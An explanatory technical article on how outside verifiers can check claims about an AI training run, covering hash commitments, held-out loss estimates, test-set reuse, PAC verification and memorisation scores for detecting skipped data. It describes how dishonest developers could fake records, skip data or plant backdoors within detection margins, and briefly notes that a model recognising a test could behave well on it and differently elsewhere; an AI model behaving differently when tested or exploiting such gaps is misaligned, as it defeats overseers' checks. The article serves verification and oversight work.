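# Verifying a training run from outside with held-out batches

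## What an outside check of a training run has to show

An outside party verifies a training run by testing a developer's claims about how it made an AI model. These claims may cover how well the model performs, which data it was trained on and how much computation the training took. The outside party did not watch the training and cannot afford to repeat it. One kind of test takes little computation because it runs the finished model without training anything. The tester measures the model's errors on data it was not trained on, and sometimes compares them with its errors on data the developer says it was trained on. How much this proves depends on exactly what the developer claims and how much the developer fixed before training began.

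### How a training run works

A neural network is a long mathematical formula whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Open-1B, a language model released by the company Gensyn in September 2026, has 1.61 billion of them. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training in unusual detail, which makes it a convenient example.

The weights start out as random numbers. The developer then feeds the model text in batches, updating the weights once per batch. For most of Open-1B's training, a batch held 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens each. A token is a word or a piece of one. At every position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.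 Open-1B's loss on text outside its training data fell from 6.59 to 2.580 during the run. A loss of 6.59 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among about 730 tokens, and a loss of 2.580 to an even choice among about 13.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one update in essentially this form:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁, Bᵢ)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights before the update, Bᵢ for the batch and L for the average loss on it. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales the step. Developers of large models use refined versions of this rule that also keep running averages of past gradients, so resuming a run partway through requires those averages as well as the weights.

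Each update starts from the weights the previous update produced, so the order of the data affects the result. Both that order and the initial weights normally come from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a single number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking values. Open-1B's seed was 42. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the training between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. Open-1B took 80,957 updates with a checkpoint every 100, which makes about 810 segments.

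A held-out batch is one that the model has not trained on. Developers watch the loss on held-out text because a model may do well on its training text just by fitting it closely.

### Provers, verifiers and commitments

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from cryptography. The prover trained the model and makes claims about the run, and the verifier tests those claims with far less computation than the run took. The prover gives the verifier a record of the training data, their order, the settings (including the seed) and the checkpoints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this record a training transcript. The paper assumes that a dishonest prover lies only if it thinks it is very likely to avoid detection.

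Every item in the record is a file on the prover's own disks, and a prover could write or alter any of them afterwards. Commitments narrow that freedom. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, a file with one comma changed gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A prover can therefore publish the hash of a file today and hand over the file next year, and the verifier can recompute the hash to see that nothing has changed in between. The published string does not reveal the file. (If outsiders could guess the contents, the prover mixes in a secret random value first, so that they cannot confirm the guess.)

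A Merkle tree does the same for many files at once. With 1,000 checkpoints, the prover hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, after ten rounds. This hash, the root, fixes all 1,000 files. To show later that checkpoint 417 was among them, the prover reveals that checkpoint and the ten or so neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, and the other 999 files stay private. Choi and colleagues recommend Merkle trees for this purpose. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking training that a client has outsourced, also relies on timing. The provider must publish its Merkle roots before anyone draws the stretches of training to audit, so it cannot tidy up only the stretches that will be audited.

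A commitment does not show that a file is genuine, because a prover can commit to an invented checkpoint as easily as to a real one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger with an entry for each training step or checkpoint. Each entry contains the documents used, the validation results and a commitment to the new weights, and a hash chain links the entries. The paper acknowledges that its checks show the record is intact and traceable but do not independently show that the training was done correctly.

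### Three claims that come apart

Suppose a prover declares a toy run of four batches, A, B, C and D, in that order, and reports a held-out loss of 2.6. The prover is making three claims. The outcome claim is that the model's held-out loss is 2.6. The process claim is that the model was trained on A, B, C and D, in that order and by the stated updates. The completeness claim is that nothing else went into the training.

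A prover can report the correct loss and still misstate how it trained the model. It may have trained on A, B and two quite different batches, E and F, or copied somebody else's weights, and a verifier who measures the loss will still get 2.6. Even accurate performance figures are weak evidence about the training procedure. Su and colleagues manipulated training updates in a way that changed a model's answers on chosen inputs but hardly affected its overall benchmark performance.

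The process can also be true while completeness is false. This time the prover did train on A, B, C and D, but also trained on an undeclared batch X between C and D. A verifier who looks for traces of the declared batches finds all four, but cannot look for traces of X because it does not know that X exists. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tests, and Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, raise it as an objection to that whole family of methods. Even a small X can matter. Donaghy and colleagues point to research in which a few data points were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less computation than the run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few points, and they aim instead to catch provers who falsify a substantial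 fraction of the data.

A developer can describe its training data honestly and still misreport the loss. This lie is the easiest to expose, because a verifier with the final weights can measure the loss.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in nearly the same way for states that have agreed on rules. They separate the accuracy of declarations about computing work, the properties of the declared models and data, and the absence of undeclared work. The last part, completeness, extends beyond a single run to hidden computing clusters and hidden uses of known ones. They also observe that a rational cheat picks whichever part has the weakest check, so excellent tests of outcome and process add little if completeness goes untested. Cryptographers use "completeness" differently. Liu and Sharma use it to mean that every honest trainer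 passes their protocol, which they prove, and they call the property that cheats rarely pass "soundness".

### Who wants such checks

Su and colleagues consider organisations, in healthcare or finance for instance, that want to adapt an existing open model to their own data and hire a provider with the necessary chips. The provider can save money by skipping parts of batches, reusing stale updates or computing at lower precision than agreed. It can also plant a backdoor. The client receives a file of weights and can see little of how the provider produced it.

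Jia and colleagues started from a different dispute, in which two parties claim the same model, perhaps after a theft, and a court or similar body has to decide who trained it. The liar wants credit for training it never did, so a scheme succeeds if faking the record takes at least as much computation as honest training. Choi and colleagues need a stronger guarantee, because their liar did train the model and wants to hide what it trained on. This liar has already done the real run and may well use more computation to produce a convincing false record, so Choi and colleagues require protection against any fake that is computationally feasible.

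Readers of research papers also have an interest in such checks. They want to know that a model with a good test score did not see the test questions in training, which is a completeness claim. They may also want to know that a trainer withheld the data it says it withheld. Liu and Sharma count 60,000 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, far more than anyone could check by retraining.

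*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists properties of a training run that regulators might base rules on: the total computation, whether the data include code for cyberattacks, the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the finished model's benchmark scores. Only the benchmark scores describe the run's outcome. A cap on computation or a ban on certain data does little unless the record of the run is complete, since a violator would leave out the offending part. Rival governments face the same problem with less trust. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development unless it can confirm that others are limiting theirs, and proposals such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) call for training records to be examined in a data centre that both sides trust.

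### Why the verifier does not simply repeat the run

The obvious check is to train the model again with the declared data, seed and settings, then compare the weights. If the prover really began from random weights, and the declared batches lead from there to exactly the declared result, then the prover can't have also trained on an undeclared batch X. In that case, the process and completeness claims are either both true or both false.

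Cost is one obstacle to repeating a training run. The research group Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Choi and colleagues note that a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on computation as all the developers combined. Training even a small model, Open-1B, took 48 Nvidia H100 chips about four weeks. Repeating that run on a single machine with eight H100s would take about 116 days at the 40,000 tokens a second that Donaghy and colleagues measured.

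The other obstacle is that different chips can get different results from the same computation. Computers round almost every result, so the order of a sum affects its value. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds to 100, then adds another 0.4 and still has 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round to 101. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues also point out that some chips round a multiplication and an addition together while others round them separately, that some treat extremely small numbers as zero, and that the same seed produces different random numbers on different hardware. Each small difference carries into the next update, so the runs drift apart.

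Some training code can now reproduce a run's weights exactly, which qualifies Choi and colleagues' 2023 statement that no two training runs return exactly the same weights. PyTorch, a widely used software library for training, has a deterministic mode, although *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes deterministic training code with minimal loss of speed. Open-1B's training code gives bit-for-bit identical results even on different makes of chip, but a run costs about five times as much as an optimised conventional one. If a prover has not made its training reproducible, the verifier has to decide how close a result must be to count as a match, and a dishonest prover can try to keep its changes within that margin.

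### A run of 1,000 segments

In a larger example than the four toy batches, a prover trains a language model in 1,000 segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. Each segment consists of 100 updates, and each update uses a batch of 1,000 passages, so the run takes 100,000 updates and uses 100 million passages. This is a little longer than Open-1B's run. The prover declares a dataset of exactly those 100 million passages, each used once, along with the seed and the settings, and reports a final loss of 2.60 on held-out text. The verifier receives the starting weights, as checkpoint 0, and the 1,000 checkpoints that follow.

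The outcome claim concerns only checkpoint 1,000, and the verifier can test it with the final weights and some text that the model has not trained on. The process claim is that, in each of the 1,000 segments, training on 100,000 particular passages in a particular order turned one checkpoint into the next. The completeness claim covers the same segments and whatever happened before checkpoint 0, since a prover could present weights that it had already trained in secret as a random start. A verifier with one per cent of the run's computation could retrain ten segments, and would have to judge the other 990 by methods that need less computation.

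## Estimating the result of training from held-out batches

To test the final loss of 2.60 that the prover reports in the 1,000-segment example, the verifier runs checkpoint 1,000 on held-out text and averages the losses. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty comes from the term "held out", which people use to mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings of "held out"

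A held-out batch is usually text that the model did not train on. Even a developer with nobody to convince needs such text, but a verifier who distrusts the developer also needs evidence that it stayed out of the training data. Liu and Sharma's protocol hashes the batches as training proceeds, so a verifier can later check whether a particular fragment was among them. This exact-match test would presumably miss a reworded copy of an exam question.

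"Held out" can also mean that the prover does not know which text the verifier will use. A prover who knows the text can score well on it without training on it, for instance by submitting the best-scoring of a hundred checkpoints. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, note that a model's owner can overfit to an evaluation set merely by knowing what is in it. The verifier therefore needs to keep the text secret whenever the prover gains from a good result.

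"Held-out" has a third use, describing text whose results the verifier has not yet looked at. Suppose a verifier sorts its text into 20 subjects, tests the prover's claim on each at 95% confidence, and reports any subject on which the claim fails. If the 20 tests are independent, an honest prover will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. The stated error rate holds only if the verifier chose the claim, the text and the threshold before it saw any scores.

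Text can be held out in one sense but not in another. If a developer keeps a public benchmark out of training, the benchmark is unused, but its contents are known. If the verifier picks web pages at random tomorrow, the prover can't know today which ones, but the model may have trained on half of them. A private exam that the verifier has already given to the prover's last five models is no longer fresh, even if no model ever trained on it.

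### Conditions for a sound estimate

The prover's claim concerns L(W), the expected loss of a model with weights W on a passage drawn at random from D, the kind of text the claim covers, such as English web pages in stated proportions. The average loss on a sample from D is an unbiased estimate of L(W) if the prover fixed W before the verifier drew the sample, the draw was random, and the verifier computes the losses itself or can check the prover's figures.

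If the prover can still change the weights after seeing the passages, it can train on them. Couteau and colleagues say that an owner who could change the model after learning the audit set falls outside their framework. The prover can commit to the weights by publishing a hash of them before the verifier draws any passages.

The draw has to be random because a prover would pick easy passages, and the loss on passages the verifier picks by hand is weak evidence of the loss on others. The claim has to specify D, since a loss of 2.60 on web pages is a different achievement from a loss of 2.60 on computer code. If a program generates the test text, the parties can derive the program's random input from a lottery draw or another public value that appears after the prover has fixed the model.

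The verifier can easily check a loss evaluation by running it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token and evaluation takes about two, so measuring the loss on 10,000 passages takes about one thirty-thousandth of the compute used in the example run. Other results take more effort to measure, especially if people have to judge each answer, so the verifier may want the prover to do most of the work.

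Couteau and colleagues work out how much of the evaluation the verifier can delegate to the prover. Suppose the prover claims that its model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the verifier wants to detect an error of one percentage point, g = 0.01. The verifier sends the prover on the order of 1/g² = 10,000 fresh questions, and the prover returns a result for each. The verifier checks that the average matches the claim, then re-evaluates a few hundred questions chosen at random. The prover would have to falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 results to shift the average by one percentage point, and 300 random rechecks would miss all the falsified results only about 5% of the time. The number of evaluations the verifier runs therefore grows in proportion to 1/g instead of 1/g².

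The number of fresh questions does not shrink in the same way. Couteau and colleagues prove that, unless the true rate is close to 0 or 1, it must be at least on the order of 1/g², however much the prover helps. Generated test data avoids this requirement, but the result is then about generated data. Couteau and colleagues' protocols also tolerate some disagreement between the two parties' judges if g is more than twice the average disagreement.

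### The estimate and its margin of error

The verifier draws n passages, measures the average loss per token ℓᵢ on each, and computes

L̂ = (1/n) · Σ ℓᵢ

If s is the standard deviation of the ℓᵢ and the passages are independent, the standard error of L̂ is s/√n, and a 95% confidence interval is

L̂ ± 1.96 · s/√n

In an invented example, s is 0.5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural) and the verifier draws 10,000 independent passages. The standard error is 0.5/100 = 0.005, so the interval extends about 0.01 either way. A measured loss of 2.605 would be consistent with the prover's 2.60, but 2.65 would not. Halving the interval takes four times as many passages.

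Researchers routinely do better than this. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports the loss on 100 subsamples of held-out data and finds a standard deviation of only 0.001 to 0.002.

The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor for small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points. Ten thousand passages are normally more than enough for the approximation to be good.

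A verifier who wants a guarantee without any approximation can use Hoeffding's inequality. If every ℓᵢ lies in a range of width B, then for any margin t

P(|L̂ − L(W)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²/B²)

Loss has no upper limit, however, because a model can give the correct token a probability as close to zero as it likes. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) deals with this by a method from Lotfi and colleagues, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction:

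p̃ = (1 − α) · p + α/V

Mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary, with a small weight α on the uniform distribution, limits the loss on any token to ln(V/α). With V = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 18.4 nats, and the mixing raises the model's loss by at most about 0.001 nats.

The guaranteed interval is very wide. In the same invented example, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.25 nats either way, 25 times the width of the normal interval. Narrowing that to 0.01 nats would take 6.3 million passages, or about two per cent of the example run's computation. The inequality uses only the range of possible losses, so it has to allow for a model whose losses are all near 0 or near 18.4. Real losses cluster much more tightly, and I see little reason for a verifier with thousands of independent passages to prefer Hoeffding's interval to the normal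 one.

Both formulas assume that passages are independent. If the verifier cuts ten passages from each of 1,000 documents, a hard document raises all ten of its losses, so the 10,000 passages carry less information than 10,000 independent ones would. With m passages per document and a correlation ρ between losses in the same document, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, which widens the interval from ±0.010 to ±0.023. The remedy is to use clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each document before squaring them. The usual reference is Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that assume independence.

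### From loss to computation

A regulator may care less about nats than about how much computation went into a model. Scaling laws connect the two. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits the final loss as

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and a, b and L₀ are constants fitted to a series of runs. L₀ is the irreducible loss, the floor that the curve approaches however large C becomes. The rest, R = L − L₀, is the reducible loss. A small error ΔL in the measured loss then corresponds to a relative error in computation of about

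ΔC/C ≈ ΔL / (b · R)

To continue the invented example, let R be 0.3 nats and b be 0.15. An error of 0.01 nats in the loss then corresponds to about 0.01/(0.3 × 0.15), or 22%, of the computation. If a prover did only half the claimed computation, the loss would be 0.033 nats too high, and the verifier would notice. Leaving out a tenth of the computation would add only 0.005 nats, which is within the margin of error.

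These values are realistic. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes the exponent at 1/6 in advance and fits only the other two constants to results from a large set of runs. The fitted curve matches those results closely. It has an irreducible loss of 1.52 and reaches a reducible loss of 0.3 at about 2 × 10²² operations. But published constants are easy to misuse. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects exponents of about 0.05 from studies that fit a power law to the total loss, without subtracting the irreducible loss. Using 0.05 in the formula above would give an error of 67% instead of 22%. The irreducible loss also differs between datasets. The same paper lists a value of 1.69 from another well-known fit, and a model with a loss of 1.82 has 0.30 nats of reducible loss by one figure and 0.13 by the other.

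A more basic problem is that the curve describes one training recipe. It applies to runs that divide their computation sensibly between model size and data, which by the usual rule means about 20 tokens per weight. Open-1B trained on roughly 240 tokens per weight, so a verifier who estimated its computation from such a curve would underestimate it. A prover with better data or methods reaches the same loss with less computation, and a prover who started from somebody else's weights may have done very little computation of their own. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, but it knew its own recipe. An outside verifier would have to learn the recipe from the prover and test it with small runs.

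### Losses recorded during training

If a run uses every passage only once, the developer gets held-out measurements without extra work. The update rule computes the loss on batch Bᵢ with the weights Wᵢ₋₁, which depend only on earlier batches, so Bᵢ is still new to the model. In the example run, where the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across passages, a batch of 1,000 passages gives the average loss to within 0.03 nats. Averaging over the 100 batches of a segment narrows this to 0.003 nats, although the average then covers weights that change slightly during the segment.

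Researchers often use this average in place of a separate validation loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* finds that the two agree to within roughly the sampling error. *Predictable Scale* (2025) compares them across many learning rates and batch sizes and finds that both are lowest at the same setting. However, its lowest training loss is 2.279, while its lowest validation loss is 2.038. That gap is far too large to be sampling error, and the most likely explanation is that the validation text was of a different kind that was easier to predict.

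The method fails once the data repeat. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models trained many times over on a smaller set of text had lower training losses but higher validation losses, because they had overfitted. Undeclared duplicates in a supposedly single-pass dataset would have a similar effect.

All this helps a developer more than it helps a verifier, who receives the loss curve as a list of numbers that the prover could have made up. A plausible shape is weak evidence that the curve is genuine. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) had a verifier train its own reference model and then judge other runs by statistics recorded at every step, including the loss, the change in loss and the size of the gradient. They tested this on three small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Even though the verifier had done a complete training run of its own, none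 of the statistical detectors rated fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics as more anomalous than honest runs. Re-running parts of the training did expose the fabrications.

A verifier with the checkpoints can at least check the reported loss curve against the weights by running each checkpoint on the first batch of the following segment. For 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about a third of one per cent of the run's compute. A match shows that the checkpoint has the reported loss on that batch, but not that the batch was new to the model.

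### How test sets wear out

The prover learns something about the test set from every score the verifier reveals. Suppose a prover submits 100 equally good models, whose scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.005 nats. The best of the 100 scores will on average be about 0.0125 nats too low, which is more than the margin of error for a single model. A prover who uses each score to design the next submission can exploit the test set further.

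In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. Organisers had been limiting the number of submissions or rounding the scores, without much theory to guide them. Blum and Hardt's algorithm shows a team a new score only if the submission beats that team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays up, so the team learns almost nothing from small lucky gains. The algorithm aims to estimate only each team's best submission accurately, not every submission. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one participant holds M accounts, the test set has to grow roughly as M/ε³ to keep the error within ε, compared with 1/ε² for a single measurement.

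Dwork and colleagues took a different approach in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, answers the analyst's questions without giving the analyst direct access to the held-out data. For each question, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the held-out set. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that this protection also runs out after a number of bad hypotheses proportional to the square of the size of the held-out set. It proposes a mechanism that answers only yes or no.

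Verifiers can copy that last idea by announcing only whether a claim passed. When new text is easy to get, drawing a new sample for every model is even simpler, and text written after the prover committed to its weights is especially useful. The techniques for limiting feedback remain worthwhile for exam questions that experts have to write.

### Whether the training history matters

The conditions for a sound estimate place no requirements on how the prover trained the model, and alignment researchers have argued over whether they should. The argument was prompted by Paul Christiano's proposal in *Learning the prior* (2020) for making AI systems generalise more as people would. Part of its appeal was that the system's questions would come from the same distribution in training and in use, which allows firm statistical guarantees.

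One critic replied that the distributions in training and in use never quite match, if only because training comes first and a model might detect the difference. The critic argued that users are really protected by being able to check a random sample of the model's answers against the truth. A sceptic asked how that differed from testing on an ordinary validation set. They eventually agreed that the checked and unchecked answers have to come from the same random draw, but that the training data doesn't. They also agreed that training on similar data makes the model perform well, but that the guarantee doesn't depend on it. They still disagreed about whether a justification that convinces a human judge is as good as a comparison with the truth.

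A properly drawn sample therefore gives a verifier a valid estimate of the loss even if everything the prover said about the training was false.

However, the guarantee covers only the average loss. If a backdoor ruins the model's predictions on one passage in a million and the loss is capped at 18.4 nats, the average rises by less than 0.00002 nats. A sample of 10,000 passages will probably not contain an example. A model that can recognise the test could also behave well on it and differently elsewhere, so the checked cases must look like the unchecked ones.

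### Whether the model is close to the best achievable

A client who pays for a training run and measures a loss of 2.60 can't tell from that number whether a better-trained model would have reached 2.50. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) observe in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that even a perfect proof of the computation would not settle this, because a provider can carry out every step correctly on poor data and deliver a poor model. They instead define a kind of proof about the quality of the result, called PAC verification after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theoretical model of learning from examples.

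The setting is simpler than language modelling. Each example has a yes-or-no label, and H is a fixed class of rules for predicting it. L(h) is the share of examples that a rule h gets wrong, and L(H) is the lowest error that rules in the class can achieve. The prover and verifier both draw examples and exchange messages, after which the verifier either rejects or outputs a rule h. For a chosen margin ε and failure probability δ, a protocol must satisfy two conditions:

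- Completeness: if the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier outputs a rule with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, even with unlimited computation, the verifier outputs a rule with L(h) > L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

A weaker version replaces L(H) with a multiple of it, such as 2 · L(H).

The verifier can easily estimate L(h) by testing the rule on a sample, as before. If it already knows that some rule in the class is nearly perfect, it needs nothing more. Otherwise it also has to estimate L(H), which is hard. As Goldwasser and colleagues remark, an error of 15% could be excellent or very poor, depending on how well the other rules in the class can perform.

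For some classes of rules, the prover can supply evidence that no rule in the class does much better. Take a medical test that declares patients ill if a blood value exceeds some cut-off. Suppose 10% of the population are ill with a value below 40, and another 10% are healthy with a value above 60. A cut-off of 60 or less misclassifies all of those healthy people, and a higher one misclassifies all of those ill people, so every cut-off misclassifies at least 10% of the population. The prover only has to name the two groups, and the verifier can confirm their sizes with a small sample.

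Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made of d cut-offs, each on its own stretch of the line. The prover now names d pairs of groups. The verifier tests whether the whole list of claimed sizes fits its sample, instead of measuring each group separately. This takes about √d examples, while learning such a rule from scratch takes about d. With d = 10,000, that is about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε. Their protocol achieves the weaker guarantee, with 2 · L(H).

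In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) obtained the full guarantee with about √d examples for a related class, rules that label a point positive if it falls in any of a fixed number of intervals. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. They also proved that no class allows a larger saving in general. To verify that no rule does better than chance, the verifier must at least distinguish random labels from labels that follow some rule. On d points that the rules can label in every possible way, it can do this only by drawing the same point twice and checking whether the labels agree. By the birthday paradox, a repeat takes about √d draws.

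Verification does not always take fewer examples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of randomly chosen rules, each of which outputs "no" on exactly half of a large set of points. If the right answer is always "yes", the best rule is the one whose "no" points come up least often. To recognise it, the verifier has to learn a good deal about how often the various points occur, which takes about as many examples as learning the rule would, whatever the prover sends.

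The classes with known savings are still very simple. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) slightly improves the protocol for intervals and gives the first one for collections of k separate rectangles in several dimensions. The rectangle protocol's sample size grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k, and for most realistic k the log factor would cancel the saving.

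This method is far from working for large networks, because nobody knows what a prover could send to show that no other setting of the weights does much better. The geometry of intervals and cut-offs keeps such evidence short, but networks have no known equivalent. An honest developer may not even be able to meet the completeness condition, because it can't tell whether its own training came within ε of the best possible weights. The √d limit is not the obstacle, since a network with 1.61 billion weights would have a √d of only about 40,000 if its VC dimension were roughly its number of weights.

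*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) covers a class broad enough to include networks of reasonable size and beats the √d limit. But it assumes a prover with unlimited computation and labels that follow a fixed rule. Text does not meet the second assumption, because the preceding words do not determine the next word.

Mutreja and Shafer suggest a more modest standard: the verifier compares the model with what a particular training algorithm would have produced, not with the best rule in the class. This is closer to what a client or regulator could reasonably ask. Their protocol works only for algorithms that get all their information about the data from queries about what share of examples has some property, and only if each round of queries divides the data into few enough groups. The verifier runs the algorithm itself and gets the answers to the queries from the prover,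 so it saves on data but not on computation. For a large training run, the verifier would have to repeat the computation of the whole run.

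## Comparing batches the model has seen with batches it has not

Held-out text can help test a prover's claim about which data it used, which a measured loss alone cannot show. A model usually predicts a passage slightly better if it has trained on it than if it has not, and held-out passages show how well the model does without that advantage. In the 1,000-segment example, if the prover trained on the 100,000 passages it declares for segment 417, checkpoint 417 should do better on them than on comparable held-out passages. It should not do better if the prover made up the checkpoint or skipped the passages.

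The verifier needs the comparison because a low loss on a declared passage may only mean that the passage is easy to predict. Researchers who study whether models reproduce their training text face the same problem. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open language model, on 3,000 samples of text it had trained on and 3,000 matched samples it had not. The model reproduced text from both groups at the same rate, so in that test a word-for-word copy of training text was no evidence of memorisation.

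### The memorisation score and its jump

Choi and colleagues measure the advantage with a memorisation score. For a passage d, a checkpoint W and a set U of held-out passages, it is

M(d, W) = L̄(U, W) − L(d, W)

where L(d, W) is the loss on d and L̄(U, W) is the average loss on the held-out passages. The score is positive if the model predicts d better than it predicts the average held-out passage.

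The score still mixes memorisation with difficulty. Suppose d is a dense legal contract with a loss of 3.100 at checkpoint 416, when the held-out average is 2.650. Its score is −0.450. After segment 417, which includes the contract, its loss is 3.060 and the held-out average is 2.648, so the score is −0.412. The score is negative both times because contracts are hard to predict, but it has risen by 0.038. Choi and colleagues therefore also use the jump in the score from one checkpoint to the next:

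ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Here Wᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment i. The jump is the drop in loss on d during the segment minus the drop in average held-out loss. Because the jump depends only on changes in loss, a passage does not get a larger jump for being always hard or always easy.

To test whether the effect was real, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They made 18,000 updates on batches of 491,520 tokens, for a total of about 8.8 billion tokens, or just under one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which divided the run into 18 segments. They computed the average score of each segment's data at each checkpoint and found that it peaked at the checkpoint that ended the segment, then declined gradually.

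Sorting the data into segments by a random order instead of the true one made the peaks disappear. With the true order, the effect appeared in most individual passages as well as in the average, so a verifier can save work by testing only a small random sample. The effect was weakest in the first segment, whose own data had only a slightly larger share of high jumps than other data.

Choi and colleagues repeated the measurements on Pythia, a family of EleutherAI models whose exact training data order is public. They chose models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, all trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large public text collection. They examined stretches of about 19 consecutive checkpoints, out of 144, from the beginning, middle and end of training. The same pattern appeared, more clearly in the larger models. A sample of 1% of the data, and sometimes 0.1%,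 was enough to see it.

### A bound on the share of data skipped

A peak at the right checkpoint shows that the prover trained on at least some of the declared data, but it could have trained on only half of a segment and claimed all of it. To limit how much the prover could have skipped, Choi and colleagues count the declared passages that look as if the model had never seen them.

The verifier first computes the jump for each held-out passage and finds the value that a chosen share p of them fall below. With p = 0.10, this threshold is the 10% quantile of the held-out jumps. The fraction-below-quantile statistic, FBQ(A, p, Wᵢ), is the share of passages in a set A whose jumps at checkpoint Wᵢ fall below that threshold. For the held-out passages it equals p by construction. For passages that the model has just trained on it should be much smaller, because training pushes their jumps upwards.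 (The formula printed in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round and picks out the top quantile, but the text, the plots and the derivation all use the bottom one.)

Suppose the prover declares the data Sᵢ for segment i but skips a share κ of it. Let W′ᵢ be the resulting checkpoint, and let f be the share of passages that would have fallen below the threshold after honest training.

1. The skipped passages are new to the model, so they behave like held-out ones, and a share p of them fall below the threshold. They contribute κ · p to the statistic.
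2. The remaining passages, a share 1 − κ of the segment, fall below it at the honest rate f. They contribute (1 − κ) · f.
3. Adding the two gives FBQ(Sᵢ, p, W′ᵢ) = κ · p + (1 − κ) · f. The second term cannot be negative, so the total is at least κ · p.
4. Dividing by p, which equals FBQ(U, p, W′ᵢ), gives the bound:

λ = FBQ(Sᵢ, p, W′ᵢ) / FBQ(U, p, W′ᵢ) = κ + (1 − κ) · f/p ≥ κ

The verifier can compute λ from losses alone, without knowing κ or f, and the skipped share can be no larger than λ.

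In an invented example, 10% of held-out passages and 1% of trained passages fall below the threshold. The verifier samples 1,000 passages from the segment and finds the following numbers on average.

| Share skipped (κ) | Skipped passages below threshold | Trained passages below threshold | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 0.145 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 95 | 0.5 | 0.955 |

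Even an honest prover gets a λ of 0.10 here, so the verifier can conclude only that the prover skipped at most a tenth of the segment. The bound tightens as f/p approaches zero.

A high λ is harder to interpret. The verifier would see a value of 0.55 if the prover had skipped half the data, but also if the prover had trained honestly on all of it and the model had memorised little, with f at 5.5%. Choi and colleagues therefore treat a high value as a reason to re-run the segment, not as proof of cheating.

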